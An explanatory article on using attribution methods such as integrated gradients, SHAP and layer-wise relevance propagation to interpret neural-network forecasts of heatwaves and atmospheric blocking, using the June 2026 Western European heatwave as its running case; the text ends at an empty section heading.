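# Interpreting neural networks to find the physical mechanisms behind extreme weather

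## What would count as a physical explanation of an extreme event?

A neural network is a computer model with a very large number of values that a training procedure adjusts until the model's outputs match known examples. Meteorologists now train such networks to forecast heatwaves, storms and long-lasting high-pressure systems, in some cases weeks ahead. Nobody writes the rules of the forecast into the network, so even a good forecast comes without an explanation. Interpretability researchers try to explain the forecast by finding the parts of the weather map, or of the network's internal workings, that it depends on. Many of them hope to learn about the weather as well as the network.

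Whether interpretations of a neural network physically explain an extreme event depends on what counts as an explanation. A mechanism is a chain of physical processes that causes an event, so changing a link in the chain changes the event. A precursor is a pattern that tends to come before an event and helps to forecast it, whether or not it is a cause. For example, a falling barometer reading is a precursor of a storm, but changing the reading would not change the storm.

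### Western Europe, June 2026

The heatwave of late June 2026 is a good example of an extreme event. Temperatures were 5 to 12 °C above the seasonal average across much of western and central Europe (Zanchi, Holmberg and colleagues, *Anthropogenic climate change amplified the June 2026 Western European heatwave*, 2026). France had its hottest June day on record, at 43.3 °C, and Germany set a provisional national record of 41.7 °C. Western Europe averaged 20.74 °C over the month, 3.05 °C above normal and a record for June (BELSPO, *June 2026 is Western Europe's warmest June on record*, 2026). The summer was also the region's warmest on record (*Modeling inter-exceedance times of extreme heat days*, 2026).

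Surface pressure was 5 to 7 hPa above normal over central and northern Europe and below normal by about the same amount over the Atlantic west of Iberia. The high barely moved for days.

### Highs, waves and blocks

Researchers usually describe such a situation by its geopotential height at 500 hPa, or Z500. This is the height, about 5.5 km up, at which air pressure falls to 500 hPa, roughly half its value at sea level. Warm air takes up more room than cold air, so the 500 hPa level is higher over a deep column of warm air and lower over a cold one. High values mark anticyclones, high-pressure systems with sinking air and usually clear skies. A map of Z500 also shows the wind, because air at that level flows roughly along the lines of equal height, and faster where the lines are closer together.

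They are most concentrated beneath the jet stream, a belt of strong westerly wind that circles the hemisphere where subtropical air meets polar air. The jet undulates in what meteorologists call a Rossby wave, with anticyclones in its northward bulges (ridges) and lows in its southward dips (troughs). A disturbance at one point on the jet can set off another ridge or trough to the east, creating a wave train, a chain of alternating highs and lows along the jet that links distant regions. *Using spatial extreme-value theory with machine learning* (Koh, Steinfeld and Martius, 2025) maps part of a wave train for 19 July 2022, around the time temperatures in the United Kingdom first passed 40 °C. A trough lay over the eastern Atlantic, with an intense anticyclone downstream over Europe and dry soil underneath it.

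Most ridges move on within a few days. Blocking occurs when a large anticyclone stays in place for days and diverts the jet stream around it. The high of June 2026 was an omega block, in which the flow bends around it in the shape of the Greek letter Ω.

There is no single agreed test for a block. *Using Explainable AI and Transfer Learning to understand and predict the maintenance* (Zhang, Finkel and colleagues, 2024) requires the height anomaly over a place to stay above a threshold (150 m in observed weather) for at least five consecutive days. *On the role of moderator and mediator variables in conditional event attribution* (2026) uses a broader rule. A grid point counts as blocked if the usual westerly flow reverses or a ridge extends beyond the northern edge of the subtropical belt, provided the blocked area covers at least 500,000 km² and lasts four days.

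The choice matters for heat. *Prediction and projection of heatwaves* (Domeisen, Eltahir and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 80% of heatwave ridges in the middle and high latitudes qualify as blocks, whereas ridges around the Mediterranean are typically too weak. A network trained to forecast blocks and one trained to forecast heat in southern Europe may therefore be modelling different kinds of high-pressure system.

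### How a stationary high heats the ground

Air near the surface can become abnormally hot in three ways. It can flow in from a warmer region (advection). It can sink into higher pressure, which compresses it and warms it by about 10 °C for each kilometre of descent. Or it can absorb heat from its surroundings, especially from sunlit ground (diabatic heating). A persistent anticyclone favours all three. Air sinks in its interior, which suppresses cloud and lets the June sun heat the ground for most of the day, and the winds on its western side blow from the south.

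How much each process contributes is still in dispute, and the June 2026 case shows why. Zanchi and colleagues point to the low west of Iberia, which drew warm, dry air from North Africa towards western Europe. World Weather Attribution's *Fossil fuel emissions have rapidly worsened European heatwaves* (2026) also mentions hot air from North Africa, along with clear skies and strong sunshine. But Domeisen and colleagues rate advection as a less important process in the mid-latitudes, Europe included. The atmospheric scientist Lukas Papritz, whom the ETH Board's *The complex interplay behind great heat* quotes, says that Saharan air reaching Europe usually glides over the cooler air at the ground. The hot air that people feel mostly comes from the Atlantic, and the heated ground and compression then warm it. On this account the Saharan air still has a part, since a warm layer aloft prevents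 the thunderstorms that would otherwise bring relief. (Iberia, being closer to Africa, does often receive Saharan air directly.)

Finding the main cause of a hot extreme requires calculating how much each physical process contributed. *Quantifying the physical processes leading to atmospheric hot extremes* (Röthlisberger and Papritz, 2023) did this by tracing parcels of air backwards in time and working out how much of their excess temperature came from each process. For the June 2021 heatwave in western North America, most of it came from diabatic heating. A weather map alone would not have shown this, because it shows a large high-pressure system whichever process dominates.

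Dry soil adds to the heat. Moist ground stays cooler because part of the sunlight reaching it goes into evaporating water. When the soil has little water left, more of that energy warms the air instead. The drier air can then reduce cloud, which lets in more sunshine and can also reduce rain, drying the soil further, although Domeisen and colleagues caution that observations support the effect on rainfall less firmly. A severe heatwave in May 2026 had already passed by June, when soil moisture was close to record lows for the season, according to World Weather Attribution.

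A full mechanism joins such processes into a chain. *Tracing the space-time causal origins of Earth system extremes* (2026) gives one for the 2021 North American heatwave. Moisture in air from the Pacific condensed and released heat, which strengthened the ridge as it moved from ocean to land. Under the ridge, air sank and warmed, cloud thinned and more sunlight reached the ground. The soil was already dry, so more of that sunlight heated the air. Scientists can measure each of these processes and, in a physics-based model, weaken or remove it to see whether the heatwave also weakens.

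### What makes heat predictable

The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in a forecast's starting state grow until, after about 10 to 15 days, forecasters can no longer predict where individual highs and lows will be. Beyond that range they can only give probabilities, which depend increasingly on slowly changing conditions such as soil moisture and sea surface temperature.

Domeisen and colleagues sort the sources of heatwave predictability by lead time, the interval between the data a forecast uses and the start of the event. Two or three days ahead, predictability comes from the formation and persistence of the ridge, the sinking air inside it and the heating from the ground. Forecasts at this range are reliable for both the occurrence and the strength of a heatwave. Long-lived groups of Rossby waves help up to about ten days ahead. Forecasters can often predict summer heatwaves two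 to three weeks ahead, though mostly only as a tendency towards warmer conditions, and they usually get the strength right only in the last week. Good soil moisture data can improve temperature forecasts for up to two months, and in eastern Europe and the Mediterranean, forecasts of strong heatwaves have some skill up to three months ahead.

June 2026 fits this fairly well. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs ensembles, sets of forecasts from slightly different starting states. In *Forecasting the European heatwaves of May to July 2026*, Magnusson (2026) finds a warmer-than-normal signal about 15 days before the peaks of the May and June heatwaves, one near London and the other at Angers in France. In case notes on a three-day London heatwave, ECMWF puts the first sign at about 12 days. Forecasts made three weeks or more ahead missed both early-summer events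 but indicated the warmth of July. Magnusson suggests that the soil, which was drier by then at the start of each forecast, may explain the growing warm signal.

Other evidence also suggests that heat leaves a trace in the land. Decancq, Mortier and colleagues (2026), in *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability*, tested forecasts of extreme heat 10 to 15 days ahead. Assuming that present temperatures would last gave smaller errors than assuming normal temperatures for the date, so extreme heat tends to follow warmth already present about two weeks earlier.

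Researchers disagree more about the blocks themselves. The traditional view is that blocks persist and so make forecasting easier, while *Spatio-temporal Dynamical Indices for Complex Systems* (2024) cites work that finds them long-lived but unusually unstable and hard to predict. Success in simulating a single event is also weak evidence about the reasons for that success. ECMWF's simulations of the 2003 European heatwave, started at the beginning of May, at first showed no sign of a hot summer, even when supplied with the observed sea temperatures. A clear heat signal appeared after the model's treatment of land, radiation and convection was improved. Domeisen and colleagues add that a later version of the forecasting system no longer reproduces that signal.

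### Two kinds of network

A task-specific network forecasts one kind of event. *Tackling the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-off in a Hierarchy of Machine Learning Models* (2024) describes several for heat over France. They take in two maps, Z500 over the whole Northern Hemisphere and soil moisture over France, both as departures from normal. The target is a single number, A, the temperature anomaly averaged over France and over the coming 14 days, and the network puts out a probability distribution for it. From that distribution follows the chance that A exceeds a threshold a, given the present state x of the inputs:

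q(x) = P(A > a | X = x)

For the hottest 5% of cases, a is 3.11 °C. Zhang and colleagues' network instead estimates the probability that a strong high over the North Atlantic will last at least five days, using geopotential height at three levels on the high's first day.

An AI weather model forecasts the global atmosphere. It takes in maps of temperature, wind, humidity and other quantities at many heights and predicts the same quantities a few hours later, usually six. Feeding the output back in as the next input extends the forecast to days or weeks. Users have to identify heatwaves from the temperature maps because the model doesn't label them. Decancq and colleagues compared six of these models: Pangu-Weather from Huawei, GraphCast from Google DeepMind, FuXi from Fudan University, ArchesWeather from INRIA, Aurora from Microsoft and AIFS from ECMWF.

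Only FuXi and ArchesWeather had smaller average errors than a forecast of normal temperatures over the whole 10-to-15-day range, by 8.0% and 5.3%. They achieved this partly by smoothing, because training rewards a low average error and a blurred map usually has a smaller error when the position of a high-pressure system is uncertain. Both did worse on extreme heat, where AIFS had the smallest errors, and ECMWF's physics-based model, the IFS, still caught a larger share of the extremes than any of the six. So an explanation of why one of these models forecast a certain temperature at day 14 may be explaining a blurred average of several possible weather patterns.

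AIFS also gave a stronger signal than the IFS 5 to 8 days before the peaks of May and June 2026. Magnusson leaves open whether AIFS forecast the large-scale pattern better or only represented hot air near the ground better. Interpretability methods ought to help with questions like this.

### Eighty years of weather and longer substitutes

Both kinds of network usually learn from a reanalysis, a gridded reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. The most widely used, ECMWF's ERA5, covers a little over 80 years. This gives an AI weather model plenty of training examples, because it can use a new one every few hours of the record, though few of them contain record heat. A task-specific network has far fewer examples. Eighty summers contain only about 530 separate two-week periods, so the hottest 5% amount to about 26 cases. Zhang and colleagues found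 just 18 North Atlantic blocks lasting nine days or longer between 1959 and 2021. A network with many thousands of adjustable values can fit 18 examples using accidental features that will not recur.

Researchers can get around the shortage by simulating weather with a physical model. The French heatwave networks were trained on a 1,000-year run of the Community Earth System Model, a full climate model. Zhang and colleagues used a much simpler three-layer model of the northern winter atmosphere. It produced 1.25 million days, about 3,400 years, in roughly 11 hours on one processor core. The run contained 88,390 days on which a high first crossed the blocking threshold. About 21% of these highs lasted five days, and 3,891 lasted nine.

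A network trained on a climate model's output learns the model's weather, which can differ from real weather. The 1,000-year run prescribes sea surface temperatures, so the experiment excludes the ocean as a source of predictability, although the real ocean can help predict the weather weeks ahead. Zhang and colleagues point out that climate models also tend to make blocks too short. They had to lower the blocking threshold from 150 m to 100 m for their simple model to produce about as much blocking as ERA5. Würsten, in an article on Röthlisberger and Papritz's work, reports that climate models accurately reproduce the present frequency and duration of heatwaves, but that researchers do not yet know whether they do so for the right physical reasons. A driver that a network finds in simulated weather therefore also needs to be checked against observations, which contain few examples.

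### From a pattern in the network to a cause in the atmosphere

Much of the work on task-specific networks relies on attribution maps, which show how much each grid point contributed to one output of the network, such as the probability of extreme heat over France. Such a map describes one network's calculation for one day. It is unrelated to the attribution of events to climate change, which compares the present climate with a cooler one to estimate how warming has changed the heat that a given kind of weather brings. For example, World Weather Attribution estimates that a June heatwave like that of 2026 would have been about 3.5 °C cooler by day in 1976 and about 2 °C cooler in 2003. Zanchi and colleagues compared similar weather patterns from 1950–1987 and 1988–2025 and found the recent ones up to 2.5 °C warmer.

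Suppose a network forecasts the June 2026 heat two weeks ahead, and an attribution map highlights a pattern X, such as a patch of dry soil or a trough over the Atlantic. A researcher might then make three claims, each stronger than the last, and each needs its own evidence.

1. The network uses X. Changing X in the input, with everything else left as it was, should change the forecast.
2. X carries information about the event. In weather that played no part in the training, knowing X should improve the forecast of the event.
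3. X helps to bring the event about. Changing X in the atmosphere, or in a trustworthy physical model of it, should change the event through a chain of known processes.

The first can be true without the second. A network that has seen only 18 long blocks may rely heavily on a feature that those 18 happened to share, and an attribution map would correctly highlight it. The second can also be true without the third if X and the event share a cause. For example, the trough west of Iberia and the high over Europe may both belong to one wave train. The trough would then be a useful sign of the high even if it contributed little to the heat.

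Dry soil is harder to judge because it is probably both a cause of heat and a sign of the weather patterns that bring it. Less evaporation heats the air. But soil dries out when skies are clear and rain is scarce, so dry soil in June is also a sign that anticyclones were frequent in spring, and whatever favoured them then may still be doing so. A network can use both connections at once, and its forecast will not separate them. Separating them takes experiments or statistical comparisons that hold the circulation fixed while the soil varies.

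## How do attribution methods assign a forecast to parts of a weather map?

An attribution map requires a rule for dividing a single number from the network's output among the grid points of the input. A task-specific network usually outputs this number directly, but the user of an AI weather model must first choose a quantity from the global forecast, such as the mean temperature over France on day 10.

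None of the methods uses the weather that followed the forecast, so on their own they can test only the weakest of the three claims, that the network uses a pattern. Different methods can also give different attributions for the same network, because an effect that depends on several grid points together can be divided among them in more than one way.

### A forecast from two grid points

A made-up forecast with only two inputs is enough to show this. Let a be the height anomaly at one grid point over France and b the dryness of the soil at another, both in standard deviations from normal. The network forecasts the coming temperature anomaly in °C:

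f = 2a + ab

A high of one standard deviation adds 2 °C. Dry soil adds nothing by itself, but under a high it adds heat in proportion to the high's strength. On this day a = 2 and b = 1, so the forecast is 4 + 2 = 6 °C above normal. The 2 °C from the product ab requires both the high and the dry soil, and the formula doesn't determine how to divide it between them.

### Gradients

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed:

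∂f/∂a = 2 + b = 3

∂f/∂b = a = 2

Raising the height anomaly by 0.1 would therefore raise the forecast by 0.3 °C, and the same increase in soil dryness would raise it by 0.2 °C. A computer can calculate the gradients for all grid points in one backward pass through the network, a procedure also used in training. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) points out that meteorologists have long calculated the same quantity for physics-based models, calling it adjoint sensitivity.

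An input can contribute a lot to a forecast even when small changes to it barely affect the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output would be 0 if x were 0. The predicted probability of a heatwave also levels off as it approaches 1, so the gradient for a very strong high-pressure system can be small when that system matters most to the forecast.

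Gradient times input is the simplest attempt to measure contribution. It multiplies each gradient by the value of the input:

contribution of input i = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

This gives 2 × 3 = 6 for the high and 1 × 2 = 2 for the soil. These add up to 8 instead of the forecast of 6 because the method counts the 2 °C from ab twice, once for each input. In a linear model, where no inputs interact, the contributions would add up correctly.

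### Integrated and expected gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to correct both problems. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a reference input x′, a "neutral" map to compare with the actual map x.
2. Change the reference into the actual map gradually, moving all grid points in proportion.
3. Calculate the gradients at each stage and average them.
4. Multiply each grid point's average gradient by the difference between its actual and reference values.

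As a formula, with t running from 0 at the reference to 1 at the actual map:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ [at x′ + t(x − x′)] dt

Along the path from the reference, normal conditions at (0, 0), the gradient for the high rises steadily from 2 to 3 and averages 2.5. The gradient for the soil rises from 0 to 2 and averages 1. The contributions are 2 × 2.5 = 5 for the high and 1 × 1 = 1 for the soil, which splits the 2 °C from ab equally. They add up to 6, the difference between the forecast and the reference forecast. Integrated gradients always have this property, which Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. For the flat function above, they also give the full contribution of 1, because the path includes the part where the function rises. In practice, calculating the average takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

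A single reference can be hard to justify. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, use the example of photographs, where the usual reference is an all-black image. Black pixels then never receive a share, even if the blackness matters. On a weather map with average conditions as the reference, the same happens to any grid point that is at its average, even if a stretch of normal pressure between two highs is part of the pattern. Their solution, expected gradients, averages integrated gradients over many references drawn from the data:

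EGᵢ = average over x′ and t of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ [at x′ + t(x − x′)]

The computer draws a random past map and a random point along the path, calculates one gradient, and repeats. Suppose half of the past days were (0, 0) and half were (0, 1). With (0, 1) as the reference, the soil is as dry as on the actual day, so it contributes 0 and the high contributes 6. Averaging these with the 5 and 1 from the (0, 0) reference gives 5.5 for the high and 0.5 for the soil.

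### SHAP values

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) takes a different approach, based on game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed dividing a team's winnings by adding the players one at a time, in every possible order, and giving each player the average of what they add. SHAP values treat the inputs as the players and the forecast as the winnings.

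Start again from (0, 0). If the high comes first, it raises the forecast from 0 to 4 °C, and the dry soil then adds 2. If the soil comes first, it adds nothing, and the high then adds 6. Averaging the two orders gives 5 for the high and 1 for the soil, the same as integrated gradients. For n inputs the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that excludes input i. Here |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the output when the network receives only those inputs. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i.

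SHAP values and integrated gradients can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider an output equal to the smaller of two inputs. A storm's strength might behave this way if it were limited by the scarcer of two ingredients. If the inputs are 1 and 3 and the reference is zero for both, integrated gradients credit the first input with the whole output, because it is the smaller one all along the path from the reference. Shapley's rule credits each input with half, because raising either one alone leaves the output at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues regard the choice between these answers as somewhat subjective.

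Exact SHAP values are impractical to calculate for a weather map because there are too many possible sets of input values. The blocking network of Zhang and colleagues takes in geopotential height on a grid of 18 latitudes, 90 longitudes and 3 levels, or 4,860 values. The number of possible sets of these values has more than 1,400 digits. Researchers therefore use approximations. Kernel SHAP fits a linear model to the network's outputs for a sample of the sets, and Deep SHAP calculates Shapley values for small parts of the network and combines them layer by layer.

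Most networks cannot run with part of the map missing, so the values of an absent input have to be filled in. One option is to take them from a reference map or from random past days, regardless of the rest of the map. This can create impossible weather, such as a single grid point of low pressure in the middle of a high. The other option is to use values that usually accompany the known ones. That keeps the map realistic but brings correlations in the weather into the explanation. Suppose a network ignores the soil, with f = 2a, and that an anomaly of one standard deviation in either input usually comes with half a standard deviation in the other. On the day with a = 2 and b = 1, the expected values given only the soil are a = 0.5 and a forecast of 1 °C. Averaged over the two orders in which the inputs can be added, the soil still gets a contribution of 0.5 °C.

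Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by filling in missing inputs with values that depend on the known inputs. To make the calculation feasible, they often assume that inputs are independent, which amounts to filling in the missing values without regard to the known ones. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two methods agree in general only if the inputs really are independent. Neighbouring grid points on a pressure map are far from independent, so a study that reports SHAP values also needs to report how it filled in the missing inputs.

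### Layer-wise relevance propagation

A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the values from the layer before by weights, adds them up with a constant (the bias) and passes on the result, usually after setting negative results to zero. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and divides it among the units of the last layer in proportion to what each contributed. It then divides each unit's share among the units of the layer before, and so on back to the map. The basic rule is

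Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ ) × Rⱼ

where Rⱼ is the share of unit j, and zᵢⱼ is the value of unit i in the layer before times the weight that connects it to j. The sum in the denominator includes the bias.

Networks of this kind are made of linear pieces, so they can only approximate a product like ab. One that matched the example's value and gradients at a = 2, b = 1 would calculate 3a + 2b − 2 near that point. If a single unit did this calculation, the bias would contribute −2, and the basic rule would assign 6 to the high and 2 to the soil, the same as gradient times input. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) proves that the two methods give the same result for any network whose units' only nonlinear step is to set negative results to zero. The proof covers the common ε rule, which adds a tiny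 number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

Other rules divide the forecast differently, and a reader cannot tell from the attribution map alone which rule was used. The α1β0 rule passes back only positive contributions, so it ignores the −2 and divides the forecast of 6 in the ratio 6 to 2, giving 4.5 and 1.5. Toms, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2019), in *Physically Interpretable Neural Networks for the Geosciences*, use this rule between layers, but for the last step back to the map they divide in proportion to the squares of the weights. In the example that ratio is 9 to 4, which gives about 4.2 and 1.8.

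Positive-only rules suit networks that choose between categories, where the aim is to find evidence for the chosen category. They suit temperature forecasts less well, because a map explaining why France will be 3 °C above normal should also show the moist soil that keeps it from being 5 °C above normal. Toms and colleagues advise care when using their version of LRP for such forecasts, and Higgs and colleagues recommend avoiding the α1β0 rule when the output can be positive or negative.

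### One forecast or the whole model

Every result so far explains one forecast. On another day with the same high but moist soil, a = 2 and b = −1, the forecast is 2 °C. With (0, 0) as the reference, integrated gradients now give 3 for the high and −1 for the soil. Researchers who want to describe the whole model often average such maps over many days. Here the average for the soil over the two days is (1 − 1) / 2 = 0, although the soil changed both forecasts. Averaging the sizes without their signs gives 1, but hides the fact that dry and moist soil had opposite effects. It helps to average dry and moist days separately. (Most of the literature calls explanations of one forecast local and those of the whole model global. Ancona and colleagues use the same words for something else, the difference between sensitivity and contribution.)

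An optimal input describes the whole model more directly. It is a map that the computer adjusts until the network forecasts the event as strongly as the researcher specifies. Toms and colleagues start with a map of zeros and run it through the trained network, which stays fixed throughout. They measure how far the output is from the target, use gradients to adjust the map to reduce the gap, and repeat until the gap stops shrinking.

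Suppose the target in the example is 6 °C. At (0, 0) the gradient for the soil is zero, so the first step strengthens only the high. After that, drying the soil also raises the forecast, and small steps end at about a = 2.08 and b = 0.89. Small steps from (0, 1) end at about a = 1.73 and b = 1.46. Both maps produce the 6 °C forecast, so an optimal input may not be the only pattern that reaches the target. Without a target or a limit on the anomalies, the adjustment would never end, because a stronger high over drier soil always raises f.

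Toms and colleagues tried both LRP and optimal inputs on El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that recurs every few years. They trained a small network to tell El Niño from its cold counterpart, La Niña, on monthly maps of sea surface temperature. It classified all 168 test months correctly. The optimal input for El Niño looked much like the observed average pattern, whether the search started from zeros or from random noise. In LRP maps of single months, the important region was the eastern Pacific for a 1998 event and the central Pacific for a 1987 event, which matches the two types of El Niño that oceanographers distinguish. The optimal input could not show this difference, because it tends to merge such types into one pattern. An optimal heatwave map for France could also merge different circulation patterns if more than one can bring the heat.

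This test was deliberately easy because the network's input map included the box of the tropical Pacific whose average temperature anomaly defines El Niño and La Niña months. Toms and colleagues report that a method based on linear regression was right only 81.5% of the time, and infer that the network's nonlinearity matters. But an average over a box is a linear calculation, so a better-chosen linear model might have done about as well as the network.

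### The reference input sets the question

The soil's contribution in the two-point example depends on what the researcher compares the day with. The three rows below show integrated gradients results for the same forecast of 6 °C.

| Reference (a, b) | What the contributions explain | High | Soil |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Why is the forecast hotter than in normal conditions? | 5 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | Why is it hotter than on a day with equally dry soil but no high? | 6 | 0 |
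| (2, 0) | Why is it hotter than under the same high with normal soil? | 0 | 2 |

None of these answers is wrong, but a study using the second reference could report that the network does not use soil moisture, while one using the third could report that only soil moisture matters to the forecast.

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, showed how the choice of reference input, usually called the baseline, affects explanations in a climate problem. They used 80 simulations of the years 1850 to 2100 from one climate model. They trained a network to take a map of one year's temperatures from a single simulation and estimate the global mean temperature for that year, averaged over all 80. To do this well, the network has to pick out the warming that all the simulations share and ignore natural fluctuations such as El Niño. Its average error was about 0.07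 °C. The researchers then explained its estimate of 15.4 °C for one map of 2022 using four different baselines.

| Reference input | Network's output for it | Difference to explain | Where the main contributions lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | about 0 °C | +15.4 °C | Most of the globe between 55°S and 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | +1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
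| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0 °C | −2.6 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

The Himalayas are among the most important regions in a comparison with the nineteenth century, but not in a comparison with zero. Neither method used in the study highlighted the strong El Niño pattern in the simulated 2025, which suggests that the network had learned to ignore such fluctuations.

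The first row calls for more caution because the tropics and subtropics are where temperatures are furthest above zero, so they would receive large contributions from almost any network that uses the whole map. This is a simpler explanation than the one Mamalakis and colleagues give, that the network has learned that heat stored in these regions keeps the planet well above 0 °C. Higgs and colleagues note more generally that an input can look important simply because it differs most from the reference. The reference here, a map of zeros, also never appeared in the training data.

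Integrated gradients and Deep SHAP gave almost identical maps in this study when they used the same reference. Mamalakis and colleagues suggest that this was because the network was small and the problem nearly linear, so the methods may not agree as closely on larger forecasting networks. Attributions depend on the reference more generally, even in a linear model, where the contribution of input i is its weight times (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) and someone has to choose the reference value x′ᵢ.

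Gradient times input and the basic form of LRP implicitly compare the input with zero, and what zero means depends on how the researchers prepared the data. The networks for heat over France in *Tackling the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-off in a Hierarchy of Machine Learning Models* use anomalies scaled to an average of zero at every grid point, so zero means average conditions. That is a sensible comparison for a heatwave, though the real atmosphere is never average everywhere at once. Higgs and colleagues suggest realistic alternatives, such as an observed day with a similar large-scale pattern or another member of a forecast ensemble. For the heat of June 2026, a comparison with a past June day that had a similar omega block but moister soil would show how soil moisture affected the network's forecast.

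### Use in weather and climate research

Most of these methods came from research on image recognition and other machine learning. *Making the Black Box More Transparent* (McGovern, Lagerquist and colleagues, 2019) collected interpretation methods for meteorologists, many of whom distrusted machine learning because it seemed to give forecasts without physical insight. At first, studies mostly interpreted a network to check that it was right for the right reasons. Toms and colleagues then brought layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to the geosciences and suggested training networks in order to interpret them, so that the explanation would be the scientific result and the forecast only a means to it. Much of the work on heatwaves and blocking follows this idea.

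Higgs and colleagues review the attribution methods now in use. SHAP is widespread, mostly for problems with a moderate number of inputs. Studies from 2025 applied it to dew point at 35 weather stations in Bangladesh, soil water movement, and a reconstruction of five centuries of monsoon rainfall. LRP is still used for networks that take maps as input, including one from 2025 that forecasts Arctic sea ice drift. For global AI weather models, which have far larger inputs, researchers in 2025 and 2026 mostly used plain gradients, which need only one backward pass and no reference. These gradients show which changes to the input would change the forecast, but researchers still have to choose a reference for comparison if they want to explain what produced it.

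These choices partly explain why attribution methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings of the inputs). They conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and they ask authors to report the reference, the treatment of absent inputs and the propagation rule along with the map. Mamalakis and colleagues found in 2022 that geoscience papers typically did not discuss the reference.

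## How accurate are attribution maps when the right answer is known?

When two attribution maps of the same forecast disagree, a researcher can't tell which to believe just by looking at them. A physically sensible map may still misrepresent how the network made its forecast, since a network can forecast well from features a meteorologist wouldn't have picked. One way to test attribution methods is to invent a problem in which every grid point's contribution is known, train a network on it, and check whether the methods recover those contributions.

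### Artificial sea temperatures

Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, built the first benchmark of this kind for the geosciences. They generated a million maps of sea surface temperature anomalies with 458 grid points each, and gave them the same correlations between places as observed monthly temperatures. A formula of their own then turned each map into a single output:

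F(x) = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈)

Each C is a line with several bends that passes through zero, and neighbouring grid points have similar lines. At one point, for example, C might add 0.3 for every degree above normal but subtract only 0.1 for every degree below. The output is the sum of the C values, so a temperature 2 degrees above normal at that point adds exactly 0.6 compared with a map of normal temperatures.

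The researchers trained a network on 900,000 of the maps and tested it on the rest. It explained just over 99% of the variance in the output, compared with 65% for a linear regression. They scored each attribution map by its correlation with the true contributions across the grid. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) all averaged about 0.8. Occlusion, which sets one grid point to zero and records how much the output changes, also averaged about 0.8. Plain gradients averaged about 0 because they measure the effect of a small change in each input rather than the input's contribution to the output.

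If the network had learned the formula exactly, occlusion would recover the true contributions exactly. Occlusion scores below 1, so the network must have learned a somewhat different formula that reproduces the outputs almost perfectly.

### Circles and squares

Many networks for weather maps are convolutional, meaning they slide small filters over the map to detect shapes. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, tested attribution on one such network. It classified 65 × 65 pixel images containing circular and square frames by which kind of frame covered more area. After training on 450,000 images, it was right just over 99% of the time. Compared with a blank image, every pixel of a square frame counts as evidence for "squares", and every pixel of a circular frame counts as evidence against it.

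| Method | Sea temperatures: average correlation with the truth | Circles and squares: correlation in example images |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | about 0 | not comparable |
| Gradient times input, basic LRP | about 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Integrated gradients | about 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Deep SHAP | not tested | 0.5–0.6 |
| LRP with the α1β0 rule | loses the sign | 0.1–0.2 |
| Composite LRP | not tested | 0.8–0.9 |

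Composite LRP applies the α1β0 rule in the convolutional layers and the basic rule in the others. Across a larger set of images, composite LRP also performed best and α1β0 worst. Integrated gradients was among the best methods for the sea temperatures but performed only moderately well on these images.

### Noise, lost signs and zeros

The middling scores are partly due to noise. A network of this kind is made up of linear pieces, and each additional layer adds more, so in a deep network the gradient can jump almost at random from one pixel to the next. This noise affects every method that relies on gradients at single pixels.

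The problem was much worse in a network about twice as deep, which counted atmospheric rivers (long, narrow bands of moist air) in simulated weather. Plain gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and basic LRP all gave maps too noisy to interpret. Composite LRP and Deep SHAP gave more encouraging maps, which highlighted the bands of wind that belonged to the rivers. However, there was no known answer to check these maps against, and the network classified only 62% of the test cases correctly.

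The α1β0 rule fails differently because it multiplies the shares by positive fractions at each layer, so every grid point gets the same sign as the output. In one of the sea temperature maps, the rule marked the whole Atlantic as raising the output, although the Atlantic was lowering it. This can happen because the rule follows only positive links, while a grid point may strengthen some units that raise the output and, more strongly, others that lower it. On a heatwave map, the rule could show moist soil as a cause of the heat even though the soil lowered the forecast.

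Some methods also assign zero contribution to any input that equals zero. To show this, Mamalakis and colleagues subtracted 1 from every pixel of the images with circles and squares and adjusted the network so that its output stayed the same. The frames now had the value 0, and gradient times input, integrated gradients and most LRP rules highlighted only their outlines. Integrated gradients failed because its reference was still an image of zeros, and shifting the reference along with the pixels would have restored the original map.

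### Tests that need no right answer

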